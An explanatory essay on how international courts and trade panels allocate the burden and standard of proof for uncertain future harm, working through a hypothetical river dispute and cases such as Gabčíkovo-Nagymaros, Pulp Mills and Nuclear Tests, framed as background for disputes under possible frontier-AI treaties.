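# How international tribunals handle scientific uncertainty about future harm, and what it means for AI treaties

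## The tribunals and the basic rules of evidence

International courts and trade panels settle legal disputes between governments. The judges usually have to work out what happened. When the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, it had to decide who was responsible for killings committed more than a decade earlier and what the killers had intended. But in 2001, Ireland brought a case against the United Kingdom because it feared that a new plant for making nuclear fuel at Sellafield, on the English coast, would contaminate the Irish Sea. The plant had not opened yet, so there was no harm for witnesses to describe, and the two governments disagreed about whether there ever would be. International judges have faced the same difficulty in cases about nuclear tests, fish stocks, hormones in beef and the climate.

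Advanced artificial intelligence now raises this question again. Some of the agreements under discussion would limit or halt work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The worst harms these agreements would guard against have never occurred, and experts disagree about how likely they are and how to estimate their likelihood. If states signed such an agreement and later had a dispute over it, somebody would have to decide how much proof of danger is enough.

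### Where a state can take a dispute

The ICJ, in The Hague, is the main court of the United Nations. It has fifteen judges, whom the General Assembly and the Security Council elect for nine years. Under the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the treaty that governs the Court, only states can be parties to a case. Companies and campaign groups cannot bring one, and a citizen's grievance reaches the Court only if a government adopts it. The Court cannot take up a matter on its own initiative, and it can hear a case only if both states have consented, however strong the complaint is. *The Court at a glance*, its short guide, describes three ways to consent. Two states may agree to submit a particular dispute. They may both belong to a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. Or each may have filed a standing declaration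 that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has filed one, though a state can write exceptions into its declaration.

A judgment binds the two parties and there is no appeal. During a case, the Court may order provisional measures, which are binding and protect the parties' rights until judgment. It may also commission its own expert opinion. It can give an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised UN body.

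A state that joins the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, by contrast, accepts binding settlement of disputes about the convention in advance, with some exceptions. According to *Jurisdiction*, from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the convention has 170 parties. Each may choose among four forums: ITLOS in Hamburg, the ICJ, an arbitral tribunal under the convention's Annex VII, and a specialised arbitral tribunal under Annex VIII. If two states have chosen differently, or one has never chosen, the dispute goes to Annex VII arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides the registry for such cases, lists fourteen of them in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, including Ireland's case over Sellafield.

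While an arbitral tribunal is being assembled, ITLOS may order provisional measures if the matter is urgent and the parties cannot agree within two weeks on who should hear the request. It generally deals with such requests within thirty days, compared with about two years for a full judgment. As written, its powers are also broader than the ICJ's. Article 41 of the ICJ Statute mentions only the rights of the parties, whereas ITLOS may also act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

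The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears complaints only from its members, which consent to its jurisdiction by joining. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a complaint goes first to consultations and then to a panel, normally of three people. A complainant that requests a panel at a second meeting gets one unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees that it should not. The United States could block a request from Brazil on 24 November 2026 only because it was Brazil's first for that panel. A panel that finds a breach recommends that the government bring its measure into line with WTO rules. If the government does not, the other members can authorise the complainant to retaliate by suspending trade concessions.

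Appeals on points of law used to go to a standing Appellate Body of seven, which no longer functions. At that same November meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, to start filling the empty seats, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no members and so prevent the report's adoption. The European Union dates the end of guaranteed binding settlement to 11 December 2019 (*EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*). Some members have agreed among themselves to use arbitration for appeals instead.

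### Burden, standard and review

An invented dispute shows how much the outcome of a case can depend on the rules of evidence. A state called Upland has licensed a chemical factory on a river that flows into its neighbour, Lowland. The factory will discharge a solvent into the river, which supplies drinking water to Lowland's towns, and Lowland sues before the factory opens. Both sides bring competent hydrologists. Lowland's model puts the chance that the water becomes undrinkable within twenty years at 60 per cent, while Upland's puts it at 5 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from one assumption, whether the mud on the riverbed traps the solvent or slowly releases it. No similar factory has operated on a similar river. There is no other evidence, and the evidence stays the same throughout the example.

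The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither establishes a fact. The ICJ usually requires whoever asserts a fact to establish it, and it reaffirmed this in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a dispute about a mill on a border river. Suppose the judges find both models credible and cannot choose between them. If Lowland bears the burden, it has failed to show that the solvent will foul the water, and the factory opens. If Upland has to show that the water will stay safe, it has also failed, and the factory stays shut. The burden matters here only because the judges cannot choose. If they had accepted Upland's 5 per cent, Upland would have won whichever side bore the burden.

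Treaties can shift the burden of proof, and WTO members have done so on one point. Once a complainant shows a breach of the trade rules, the government at fault has to rebut a presumption that the breach did damage. The effect of the burden also depends on who is suing whom. Lowland, which fears harm, is the claimant, but at the WTO the state that fears harm is usually the defendant, because it has banned a product and an exporting state has complained. Foster points out in *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011) that a lighter burden for the side worried about an uncertain danger would help claimants in pollution cases and defendants in trade cases.

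The standard of proof is how convinced the judges must be before they treat a fact as established. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds that the burden of proof is relatively easy to identify in international cases, but that the standard has no clear benchmark. National lawyers are used to ranked standards. Preponderance of the evidence is a low one, requiring only that one side's evidence outweigh the other's, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means near-certainty, is the highest. The ICJ uses looser phrases, such as "sufficient" or "convincing" evidence, and *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that these are other names for the same standards. The Court has required more for what it calls charges of exceptional gravity. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional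 Gravity* (2023) describes how it required "fully conclusive" evidence on every element of genocide. Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, concludes that the Court adapts the standard to the context, and that sensitivity to the interests of the states before it influences the choice most.

In the river example, suppose the judges find Lowland's model slightly more convincing. On a preponderance of the evidence, Lowland wins, because the judges think the water is more likely than not to go bad. If they require fully conclusive evidence, Lowland clearly loses. If a plausible case of serious harm is enough, Lowland wins and the judges don't have to choose between the models.

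The standard of review is how closely a tribunal re-examines a decision that a government has already made. Upland's environment ministry studied the factory before licensing it. Judges who look at the science afresh must still settle the burden and standard of proof. Judges who ask only whether the ministry gathered the relevant studies and gave reasons that follow from them will probably find for Upland, because a ministry that relied on one respectable model and explained why has acted reasonably, even if the judges would have chosen the other model. But if the ministry never studied the mud, Upland can lose even under this lighter review, without anyone having to prove anything about the water. WTO panels must make "an objective assessment of the facts", a phrase that leaves open how far a panel should defer to the government whose measure is being challenged.

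### Three kinds of doubt

"Scientific uncertainty" covers several different situations, and the rules of evidence work better in some than in others.

Sometimes the experts know the probability. Suppose a century of records shows that the river runs too low to dilute the solvent in one summer out of ten. Nobody can say whether next summer will be dry, but judges could accept the one-in-ten figure even under the highest standard of proof. They would still have to decide, without help from the hydrologists, whether a neighbour must put up with that risk.

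In other cases the experts agree on how the harm would happen but don't know how likely it is. Suppose the factory's filter is a new design. Everyone knows what happens if it breaks, but there is no record of how often it does. Tests would eventually provide that record, but the tribunal may have to rule first, and then the outcome depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

The mud is a harder problem because the experts disagree about the model itself. The figures of 60 and 5 per cent come from two different accounts of how a river behaves. Neither team would endorse the average, 32.5 per cent, which depends on giving both models equal weight. The teams are arguing about how much weight each model deserves. The judges, who are lawyers, have to choose between the two groups of scientists or find a way to rule without choosing.

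Mbengue (2012), in *Scientific Fact-finding by International Courts and Tribunals*, describes scientific facts as "uncertain facts". He says ordinary fact-finding confirms truths, while scientific fact-finding yields probabilities. That description fits the dry summers well, but it fits the filter and the mud less well because scientists have no agreed probability to offer there.

### The precautionary approach

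The best-known answer to this kind of doubt is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at the UN's environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. It says that states should apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Lawyers quote the next sentence, which says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty ...".

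Principle 15 is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only where there is a threat of grave harm, and it contains no test for when a suspicion becomes a threat. The measures must also be worth their cost. Under the principle, doubt does not oblige anyone to act, but it is no longer an excuse for waiting. The text covers what governments should do and does not address what judges should require as proof.

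The legal status of the precautionary approach is disputed. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, and Article 38 of the Statute directs the ICJ to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, so the approach binds a state there only if it has become part of one of these. In his *Separate opinion* in the Pulp Mills case, Judge Cançado Trindade counted it among the principles of environmental law that the Court was free to apply, and said the majority had passed over it "for reasons which escape my comprehension". In the same case, Argentina argued that precaution, as built into the two countries' river treaty, reversed the burden of proof, and Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could do that. Some scholars read the approach as requiring whoever proposes an activity to prove it harmless, but twenty years after Rio, *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation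 of the Burden of Proof* still found the approach's meaning and application ambiguous.

### Past breach and future danger

Foster writes that precaution "sits awkwardly with the usual precepts of adjudication", because these revolve around the proof of facts. If Upland's factory had poisoned the river last year, there would be water samples and hospital records, and the standard of proof would set how sure the judges had to be that it happened. Article 36 of the Statute seems to refer to this kind of situation when it lists, among the disputes that states may submit, those over "any fact which, if established, would constitute a breach". A poisoning feared for the next decade is not yet such a fact, and no evidence available at the hearing could show that it happened, even on a low standard of proof.

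Lowland's lawyers have two ways around this. The first is to prove a present risk instead of a future event. Suppose the law forbids Upland to impose a significant risk on its neighbour. If a 5 per cent chance of losing the water supply counts as significant, Lowland wins on Upland's own figure, and the judges don't have to settle the question about the mud. The parties would then argue about what counts as "significant", and about whether creating a risk can breach a duty when no damage has followed.

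The lawyers can also look for a duty that Upland has already broken. States often owe each other duties of conduct. These include carrying out an environmental impact assessment (a study, made before a project starts, of the damage it may do), notifying the neighbours, and exercising due diligence, which means making the effort a responsible state would make, without guaranteeing the result. Trade law has a similar duty in the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on restrictions that protect human, animal or plant health. It requires a risk assessment, a documented evaluation of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. If Upland never did its study, Lowland can prove that from documents in the ordinary way, even if the river stays clean. The drawback is that Upland may then do the study, reach a conclusion it had already decided on, and open the factory.

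A ruling about the future can also go out of date. Suppose Lowland loses, and five years later new measurements show it was right about the mud. The ICJ can revise a judgment when a party discovers a fact that was unknown to the Court and might have been decisive, but the fact must have existed at the time of the judgment. The mud's behaviour might qualify because the mud behaved that way all along, but a filter that began to leak in the fourth year would not. Foster proposes a new kind of reassessment proceeding for exceptional cases like these.

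## Who must prove a future harm, and how firmly

Whoever asserts a fact must prove it, a rule lawyers call *onus probandi incumbit actori*. The International Court of Justice held in its Pulp Mills judgment that this rule applies to the state defending a case as well as the state bringing it. A government that excuses its conduct by pointing to a danger therefore has to prove the danger.

The Court has applied this rule to feared or alleged damage in three judgments, from 1997, 2010 and 2015. All three concerned rivers, and in each the state that feared for its river failed to prove its case, though for different reasons.

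### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, with a large power station at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and a smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. Gabčíkovo was to run in "peak mode", sending water through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. The dam at Nagymaros would even out the surges downstream. In May 1989, with the Gabčíkovo dam about 85 per cent complete, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the Nagymaros dam.

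Both sides accepted that the treaty was in force and that neither could stop work alone, so Hungary needed an excuse. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". International law recognises necessity as an excuse only in exceptional cases. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice took the conditions for necessity from a draft by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. The state must be protecting an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and breaking its obligation must be the only way to do so. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or have helped cause the situation. The state is not the sole judge of whether it has met these conditions.

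Hungary predicted that the riverside wells supplying two-thirds of Budapest's water would yield less water of lower quality, and that the groundwater under a large wetland plain would fall. The judges readily agreed that Hungary had an essential interest in preventing this harm. The peril was harder to establish, partly because Hungary's own scientists had expressed doubts. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that the risk of building as planned was unacceptable, but also that "we do not have adequate knowledge of the consequences of environmental risks" and that nobody could say the damage would certainly follow.

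The International Court of Justice read that report as a gap in the proof, whereas someone who favours precaution would read it as a reason to stop building. The judges reasoned that a peril is a kind of risk, so Hungary did not have to show damage, but it did have to show that the risk really existed in 1989. Uncertainty alone could not establish that, and "mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. The peril also had to be imminent, which they said goes far beyond being possible. A peril far in the future might still count as imminent if the state can establish, when it acts, that its arrival is "certain and inevitable".

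The opening is narrow. It would help a state whose wells will turn salty in forty years according to hydrology that everyone accepts. But it would not help Lowland, the downstream state in the invented river dispute, if Lowland had broken a treaty to block the factory and then pleaded necessity, because even judges who fully believed its model would find only a 60 per cent chance of harm over twenty years, which is neither certain nor inevitable. The Court seems to have been willing to accept a proven risk when the danger was close at hand, but it asked for near-certainty of harm when the danger was distant.

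Hungary's specific claims also failed. The dangers from the Nagymaros reservoir were long-term, and they depended on how far the plant ran in peak mode, which the two governments had not settled. The threat to Budapest's water was more pressing, but the extraction of building materials had already deepened that stretch of the riverbed before 1980. Stopping work was not Hungary's only option, because it could have put gravel back into the river or purified river water at a higher cost. Hungary had also asked for the works to go faster three months before it suspended them. The Court concluded that, because of this request, Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the peril.

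Hungary feared that slow natural processes would cause harm around Gabčíkovo. The Academy had written that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the project was complete. The Court cited this against Hungary, as a sign that nobody had verified the peril. But if only a finished dam could supply the data, neither Hungary nor Czechoslovakia could have proved beforehand whether it was safe.

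The judges did not decide whose science was better. They said they did not need to, because Hungary had not proved the peril it claimed, whichever side's science was right. They also found Czechoslovakia in breach for operating its own scheme, which diverted most of the river. They called on both countries to carry out the treaty while taking account of what had changed since 1989.

How far this applies beyond necessity is debatable. Necessity excuses a state for breaching an obligation, so a court has good reason to make it hard to plead. A state that relies on a rule about preventing pollution doesn't need an excuse, so it doesn't have to show a "grave and imminent peril".

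### Argentina and the pulp mill

Argentina was in that better position. It accused Uruguay of breaching a 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay, which forms their border, by licensing a pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank at Fray Bentos. Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that the mill "will not cause significant damage to the environment". As a fallback, it argued that the treaty placed the burden equally on both sides, so Uruguay had to persuade the judges that the mill was harmless and Argentina had to persuade them that it was harmful.

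The International Court of Justice (2010) rejected both arguments. It held that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but that this did not mean precaution "operates as a reversal of the burden of proof", and that nothing in the treaty placed the burden equally on both sides. The judges gave no further reasons. They did say that a defendant should co-operate by providing evidence it holds. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to data about the mill, but the judges answered that Argentina had gathered a great deal itself and that Uruguay's material had been available to it.

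When Argentina went to the Court in 2006, the mill was still being built and its effects could only be forecast. Production started in November 2007, and by the time the judges ruled in April 2010, they had about a year and a half of measurements from the working mill, running to the middle of 2009. Argentina now had to show that harm had happened, and it failed to do so for one pollutant after another.

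On one day in January 2008, the mill's wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds, against a limit of 6. The Court found no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode. Argentina also alleged that dissolved oxygen in the water had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, which would have breached the agreed minimum of 5.6. The Court found no support for reading those figures as dissolved oxygen. Uruguay had pointed out that they measured the demand for oxygen, which is lower in cleaner water.

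Phosphorus was a more serious concern, because both sides agreed that the river had too much of it. Uruguay said that about 19,000 tonnes entered the river each year and that the mill contributed some 15 of them, less than a tenth of one per cent. Argentina did not dispute these figures. When algae bloomed on the river in February 2009, Argentina blamed the mill and Uruguay blamed sewage from carnival crowds in an Argentine town. The Court found that Argentina had not established that the mill caused the bloom. On dioxins, Argentina relied on a single fish with elevated levels, but the species is highly migratory and the river has many other industries.

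Existing pollution weakened the case of the state complaining of more. The dirtier the river already was, the smaller the mill's share looked, and the harder it became to trace any one effect to the mill. A rule that depends on who caused a particular harm works badly when many contributors create the danger, even if nobody doubts that the total is harmful.

The Court also left unclear how convinced it needed to be. Within about forty paragraphs it faulted Argentina for lacking "clear", "convincing", "sufficient" and "conclusive" evidence, without explaining whether these words meant different things. Judge Greenwood, who voted with the majority, wrote in a separate opinion that Argentina should have to prove its facts only on the balance of probabilities, because a higher standard would make it almost impossible for a state to prove its case in an environmental dispute. He still found that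 Argentina had not met this standard. The Court held by eleven votes to three that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river, though it found that Uruguay had failed to notify and negotiate properly before authorising the mill.

### Nicaragua and the road

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015) dealt with two joined cases between Nicaragua and Costa Rica. In one, Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica was building beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Both sides agreed that rain washed soil from the roadworks into the river, but they disagreed about how much.

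| | Nicaragua's experts | Costa Rica's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sediment from the road, tonnes a year | 190,000 to 250,000 | about 75,000 |
| Total sediment in the river, tonnes a year | about 13,700,000 | about 12,678,000 |
| Road's share of the total | roughly 1.4 to 1.8 per cent | about 0.6 per cent |

(The shares in the middle column follow from dividing Nicaragua's figures. Costa Rica put the result at 1 to 2 per cent.)

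The Court saw no need to choose between the experts. It took the highest estimate, that the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment load, and held that it could not infer significant harm from that, especially since the load varies so much naturally. Lowland could win on Upland's own figure if a 5 per cent risk was enough to breach the law. In this case, using the other side's figure helped the defendant, because Nicaragua's claim failed even on Nicaragua's own numbers.

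Nicaragua had argued that any measurable harm is significant, and that the river already carried so much sediment that every extra tonne did damage. The judges rejected both points because the river naturally carries large quantities of sediment, nobody had set a maximum, and Nicaragua had not shown that the river was near a critical level.

They were also unhappy with the kind of evidence Nicaragua brought. The only direct measurements came from a Nicaraguan government institute, which sampled the river in 2011, before most of the road existed, and in 2012, during construction. These showed no significant effect. Costa Rica said Nicaragua could simply have sampled the water upstream and downstream of the works. Nicaragua replied that sampling was of little use when nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road. On the claim that sediment was silting up the lower river,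 the Court observed that Nicaragua's case "once again rests on modelling and estimates" without empirical data to support them.

That remark should worry anyone claiming future harm, since a forecast cannot rest on measurements of events that haven't happened. But the Court's own 2 per cent ceiling came from modelled quantities, because nobody had measured either the soil leaving the road or the river's total load. The judges used a model to set an upper limit on the harm, but were much less willing to accept one as proof that harm had occurred.

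During the hearings Nicaragua stopped claiming that the road was damaging the river's fish and other species, and claimed instead that it risked damaging them. The Court still found that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm to the ecosystem, and it called the warnings about future toxic spills "speculative". So a claimant under the duty not to cause significant harm to a neighbour apparently cannot win by proving a present risk, which was one of the two ways Lowland's lawyers could have got around the problem. Risk did count elsewhere in the judgment, where the Court held unanimously that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's environmental impact before building it.

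The judges rejected Nicaragua's remaining claims by thirteen votes to three. In the joined case, they also rejected Costa Rica's complaint that Nicaragua's dredging had harmed a Costa Rican wetland. Like Nicaragua, Costa Rica had no proof of harm.

### From "clear and convincing" to "fully conclusive"

The oldest standard of proof for harm between neighbouring states comes from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, Canada, whose fumes drifted into the United States. According to InforMEA, a UN information portal on environmental treaties, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, and turned to future harm in 1941. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records its ruling that no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes if the harm is serious and the complaining state proves it by "clear and convincing evidence".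 In American law, that standard is stricter than a preponderance of the evidence but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Trail Smelter is a limited precedent for ruling on harm that has never happened before. The arbitrators ordered the smelter to refrain from causing future damage, even though they found no new damage since their earlier award. But the smelter had already injured the same valley, and the arbitrators had already measured the loss, so the future harm at issue was a repetition, which is much easier to prove than a first occurrence.

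The standard of proof is highest for accusations of grave wrongdoing. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court held that such an exceptionally grave charge required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached. Britain still won on the narrower ground that Albania must have known about the mines. Because Albania had exclusive control of the territory, Britain could not get direct proof of what Albania knew. The Court therefore allowed Britain "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", so long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

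As in Corfu Channel, a tribunal can help a claimant who lacks access to the evidence without shifting the burden of proof. The judges let Britain use a wider range of material, but Britain still had to prove its case.

In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice built on Corfu Channel and required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had been committed. For the separate duty to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court found that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it.

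That second finding has some bearing on future harm, because the Court held that a state must act from the moment it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. Bosnia could prove what Belgrade knew about a risk with ordinary evidence such as reports and contacts, even to a high standard. But the Court also held that a state is responsible for breaching this duty only if genocide actually takes place, so no such claim can succeed before then.

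Most cases fall between these extremes, and in them the Court tends to ask for "sufficient" evidence. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, reviewed the Court's practice quantitatively and studied selected cases closely, and found the practice inconsistent and poorly explained. In the three use-of-force cases she studied, for example, the Court required "clear and convincing" evidence in the Nicaragua case against the United States, "conclusive" evidence in the Oil Platforms case and "convincing" evidence in the Armed Activities case. In boundary disputes, by contrast, she says the Court often chooses the option that the evidence makes most plausible.

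Bills proposes an "open-close" model to explain how judges choose a standard of proof, and does not conclude that the choice is arbitrary. In this model, the judges are open to a wide range of legal, procedural and moral considerations, but institutional limits and the political sensitivities of the states before them narrow that range. The judges show restraint and ask for more proof when the stakes for a government are high, and are more pragmatic when the stakes are lower, partly because they have to protect the Court's legitimacy with the states that use it.

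If she is right, the standard of proof rises with the gravity of the accusation, which can conflict with precaution. On a precautionary view, the worse a possible harm is, the less proof anyone should need before acting. Yet claiming that a neighbouring state is about to cause a catastrophe is also a grave accusation, and judges who exercise restraint may ask for more proof of it. A grave harm does not always involve an equally grave accusation, since a state may create a terrible risk through carelessness, without the intent that makes genocide so serious a charge. The Court has not said whether the gravity of the harm or of the accusation should count when the harm is an accident that has not yet happened.

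### Should the burden move?

Some judges and scholars think a state that creates a risk should have to prove its activity is safe, partly because that state may hold most of the necessary information. Judge Weeramantry made this argument in dissent when New Zealand tried in 1995 to revive its case against French nuclear tests, and he described the precautionary principle as the law's answer to the problem. In Pulp Mills, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented mainly over the Court's failure to appoint experts, but they also objected to its reliance on its traditional approach to proof in a case full of science. Foster examines both the justification for a precautionary reversal of the burden and the techniques for carrying it out, and also proposes the reassessment proceeding for judgments that new science has made outdated. With a reversed burden, this proceeding would give a state that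 lost because it could not yet prove safety a way back to court.

The other main argument is about the losses from each possible mistake. Call the loss from a poisoned river H and the loss from keeping a safe factory shut S. If the chance of poisoning is p, opening the factory has an expected loss of p × H and keeping it shut has an expected loss of (1 − p) × S. Keeping it shut has the smaller expected loss whenever p is greater than S ÷ (S + H). If H is nineteen times S, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent, and even the estimate from Upland's optimistic model reaches it.

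This is a strong argument for lowering the standard of proof, but it doesn't show that the burden should move. The burden matters when the judges can't settle on a value of p at all, as with the mud in Lowland's river. The critics' best reply to reversing it is that nobody can prove a thing is harmless. If Upland had to prove safety with fully conclusive evidence, no factory on an unstudied river would ever open. But if it had to prove safety only on the balance of probabilities, it would win whenever the judges found its model slightly more convincing. "Reversing the burden" could mean either rule, so the argument for it is incomplete unless it specifies which.

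Reversing the burden might also have changed less than supporters of a reversal hope. Uruguay told the Court that it would win even if it bore the burden, because it had independent studies and Argentina's case was weak. The monitoring data make that plausible. Costa Rica could probably have met a moderate burden too, because its ceiling of 2 per cent came from Nicaragua's own figures. A reversal would have mattered most in Hungary's case, because nobody had the data.

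The Gabčíkovo case also shows how awkward reversing the burden of proof can be. An international fact-finding mission reported in 1992 that leaving the nearly finished system unused could cause serious environmental problems. Because building and stopping were both risky, it is unclear which government would bear the burden under a rule that places it on whoever creates the risk.

Governments also object that reversing the burden of proof would give each of them some control over what others do on their own territory. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay argued that one side should not have a "right of veto" over projects essential to the other's development. It was answering Argentina's claim that Uruguay had to stop building until the Court ruled, but the same concern applies to a reversed burden. The Court rejected Argentina's claim and added that the treaty did not make it the final judge of whether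 to authorise the mill. If the burden were reversed and the standard of proof were high, judges would come close to playing that role.

There is also a danger of abuse, because a rival could delay a project merely by voicing a fear, and judges would struggle to tell real alarm from second thoughts about the cost. In 1983, Hungary had asked to slow the Danube works for reasons that the Court described as essentially economic, with ecological concerns second. The usual answer is to require the worried state to present credible evidence of serious harm before the other side has to respond. That would stop frivolous claims, but judges would still have to decide how credible the evidence must be, so they would face the question of the standard of proof at an earlier stage.

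Uruguay objected to reversing the burden of proof because no treaty provision explicitly required it, and the Court likewise relied on the 1975 treaty's silence when it refused to divide the burden equally. States that want the builder to prove safety can therefore write that into a treaty. They would be wise to specify the standard of proof as well, because the Court has used its own terms loosely.

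## Temporary orders before the science is settled

Hungary, Argentina and Nicaragua lost because, even after a full case, they could not prove the harm they feared. A state can sometimes get a court to act much earlier, on much weaker evidence, by asking for provisional measures. Judges decide these requests in weeks or a few months, before either side has fully argued the science. Australia won an order in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), even though its own National Radiation Advisory Committee had concluded in reports from 1967 to 1972 that fallout from French tests did not endanger Australians' health.

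### What the applicant has to show

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court indicate provisional measures if it considers that circumstances require them. The article lists no specific conditions, so the Court and its predecessor developed five between 1927 and 2009. Lowland's dispute with Upland over the solvent factory shows how these conditions work together.

Lowland first needs apparent jurisdiction, which lawyers call jurisdiction *prima facie*. The treaty or declaration it cites must appear to give the Court jurisdiction, but the Court does not have to be finally satisfied that it does. If both states belong to a river treaty that sends disputes to the Court, Lowland meets this test, even if Upland has a decent argument that the treaty doesn't cover factories. The present wording of the test dates from the early 1970s. In 1951 the Court ordered measures in Britain's case against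 Iran over a nationalised oil company, and a year later it found that it had no power to hear the case.

The rights Lowland claims must also be plausible. This is the newest condition. The Court first stated it in 2009, in a case between Belgium and Senegal over the prosecution of Chad's former president. Lowland only has to show that the treaty can reasonably be read as protecting it from a risk of pollution, not that this reading is correct.

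The order must be linked to those rights. In 1990 the Court refused to stop Senegal's activities in waters that Guinea-Bissau also claimed, because the main case was about whether an arbitral award was valid, not who owned the waters. If Lowland sued Upland only for failing to consult it, Lowland might not get an order keeping the factory shut.

The harm must be irreparable, an idea that goes back to a 1927 order of the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Lost income usually doesn't qualify because money can replace it, but a poisoned water supply would.

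Urgency is the hardest condition for Lowland to meet. The Court explained it in 1991, when Finland complained that a Danish bridge would block the passage of tall drilling rigs. The Court refused a temporary order because the bridge would not obstruct any ship before the end of 1994, and it expected to rule by then. It now requires a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm before its final judgment. The 60 per cent risk of poisoning is measured over twenty years, and the judgment may be only two years away. Lowland's lawyers have to argue either that the poisoning could come early or that the first discharges would make later poisoning unavoidable.

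ITLOS applies a similar test. But when it acts before an arbitral tribunal has been formed, it usually assesses urgency only for the period until that tribunal can take over, which may be a few months.

For decades lawyers disagreed about whether states had to obey these orders, because under Article 41 the Court may "indicate" measures that "ought" to be taken. In 2001 the Court held in the LaGrand case that its provisional measures are binding. It had ordered the United States on 3 March 1999 to do all it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the American authorities had not told in time of his right to consular help. Arizona executed him the same day, and the Court found that the United States had breached the order.

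That ruling probably helps explain the plausibility condition. In a 2006 separate opinion in the Pulp Mills proceedings, Judge Abraham argued that the Court could not give a state binding instructions merely because another state claimed a right, and that it first had to make some check that the right existed. The Court adopted that requirement in 2009.

### French nuclear tests in the Pacific

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above its Pacific territories between 1966 and 1972, including several hydrogen bombs. When it planned another series for 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued. Australia asked for an order against any further atmospheric tests, while New Zealand asked for an order only against tests that caused fallout (International Court of Justice, 1973).

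France replied by letter that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction. Its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes about national defence, and it considered the 1928 treaty that Australia also relied on to be defunct. It appointed no representative and did not attend the hearings. The Court held that a state's absence cannot by itself prevent an order.

Australia said that the tests had deposited fallout across the southern hemisphere, left measurable radioactive material in food and in people, and exposed Australians to additional radiation. It argued that any such material was potentially dangerous and any injury irreparable. In a diplomatic note that Australia attached to its application, France had responded by citing the Australian committee's reports and asking what rule set the pollution threshold it had supposedly crossed.

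Without deciding who was right about the fallout, the judges found it enough that the information before them, including fourteen years of reports from the UN's scientific committee on radiation, "does not exclude the possibility that damage to Australia might be shown" to result from the tests and to be irreparable. This was a very low standard, since damage did not have to be likely and Australia did not have to show it yet. Uncertainty was enough for the Court to order France to change its plans in 1973, although in 1997 it told Hungary that uncertainty alone could not establish a peril.

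One judge went further. In a declaration attached to the order, he wrote that the UN reports gave reasonable grounds to conclude that more fallout was likely to cause harm that compensation could not repair. The majority did not commit itself to that view in the order.

It also helped that Australia claimed a right to decide for itself whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. If fallout landing without permission violates that right, nobody has to prove that anyone will fall ill. The International Court of Justice protected only Australia's claim about fallout on its territory and saw no need to protect the freedom of the high seas. By eight votes to six, it indicated that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia, and made a matching order for New Zealand. The orders left France free to test underground.

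The dissenters mostly objected to the Court acting at all. Judge Ignacio-Pinto asked whether the Court could lawfully stop France from testing on its own territory merely because Australia wished it. Even Judge Jiménez de Aréchaga, who voted for the order, said that a judge must consider jurisdiction as fully as time allows.

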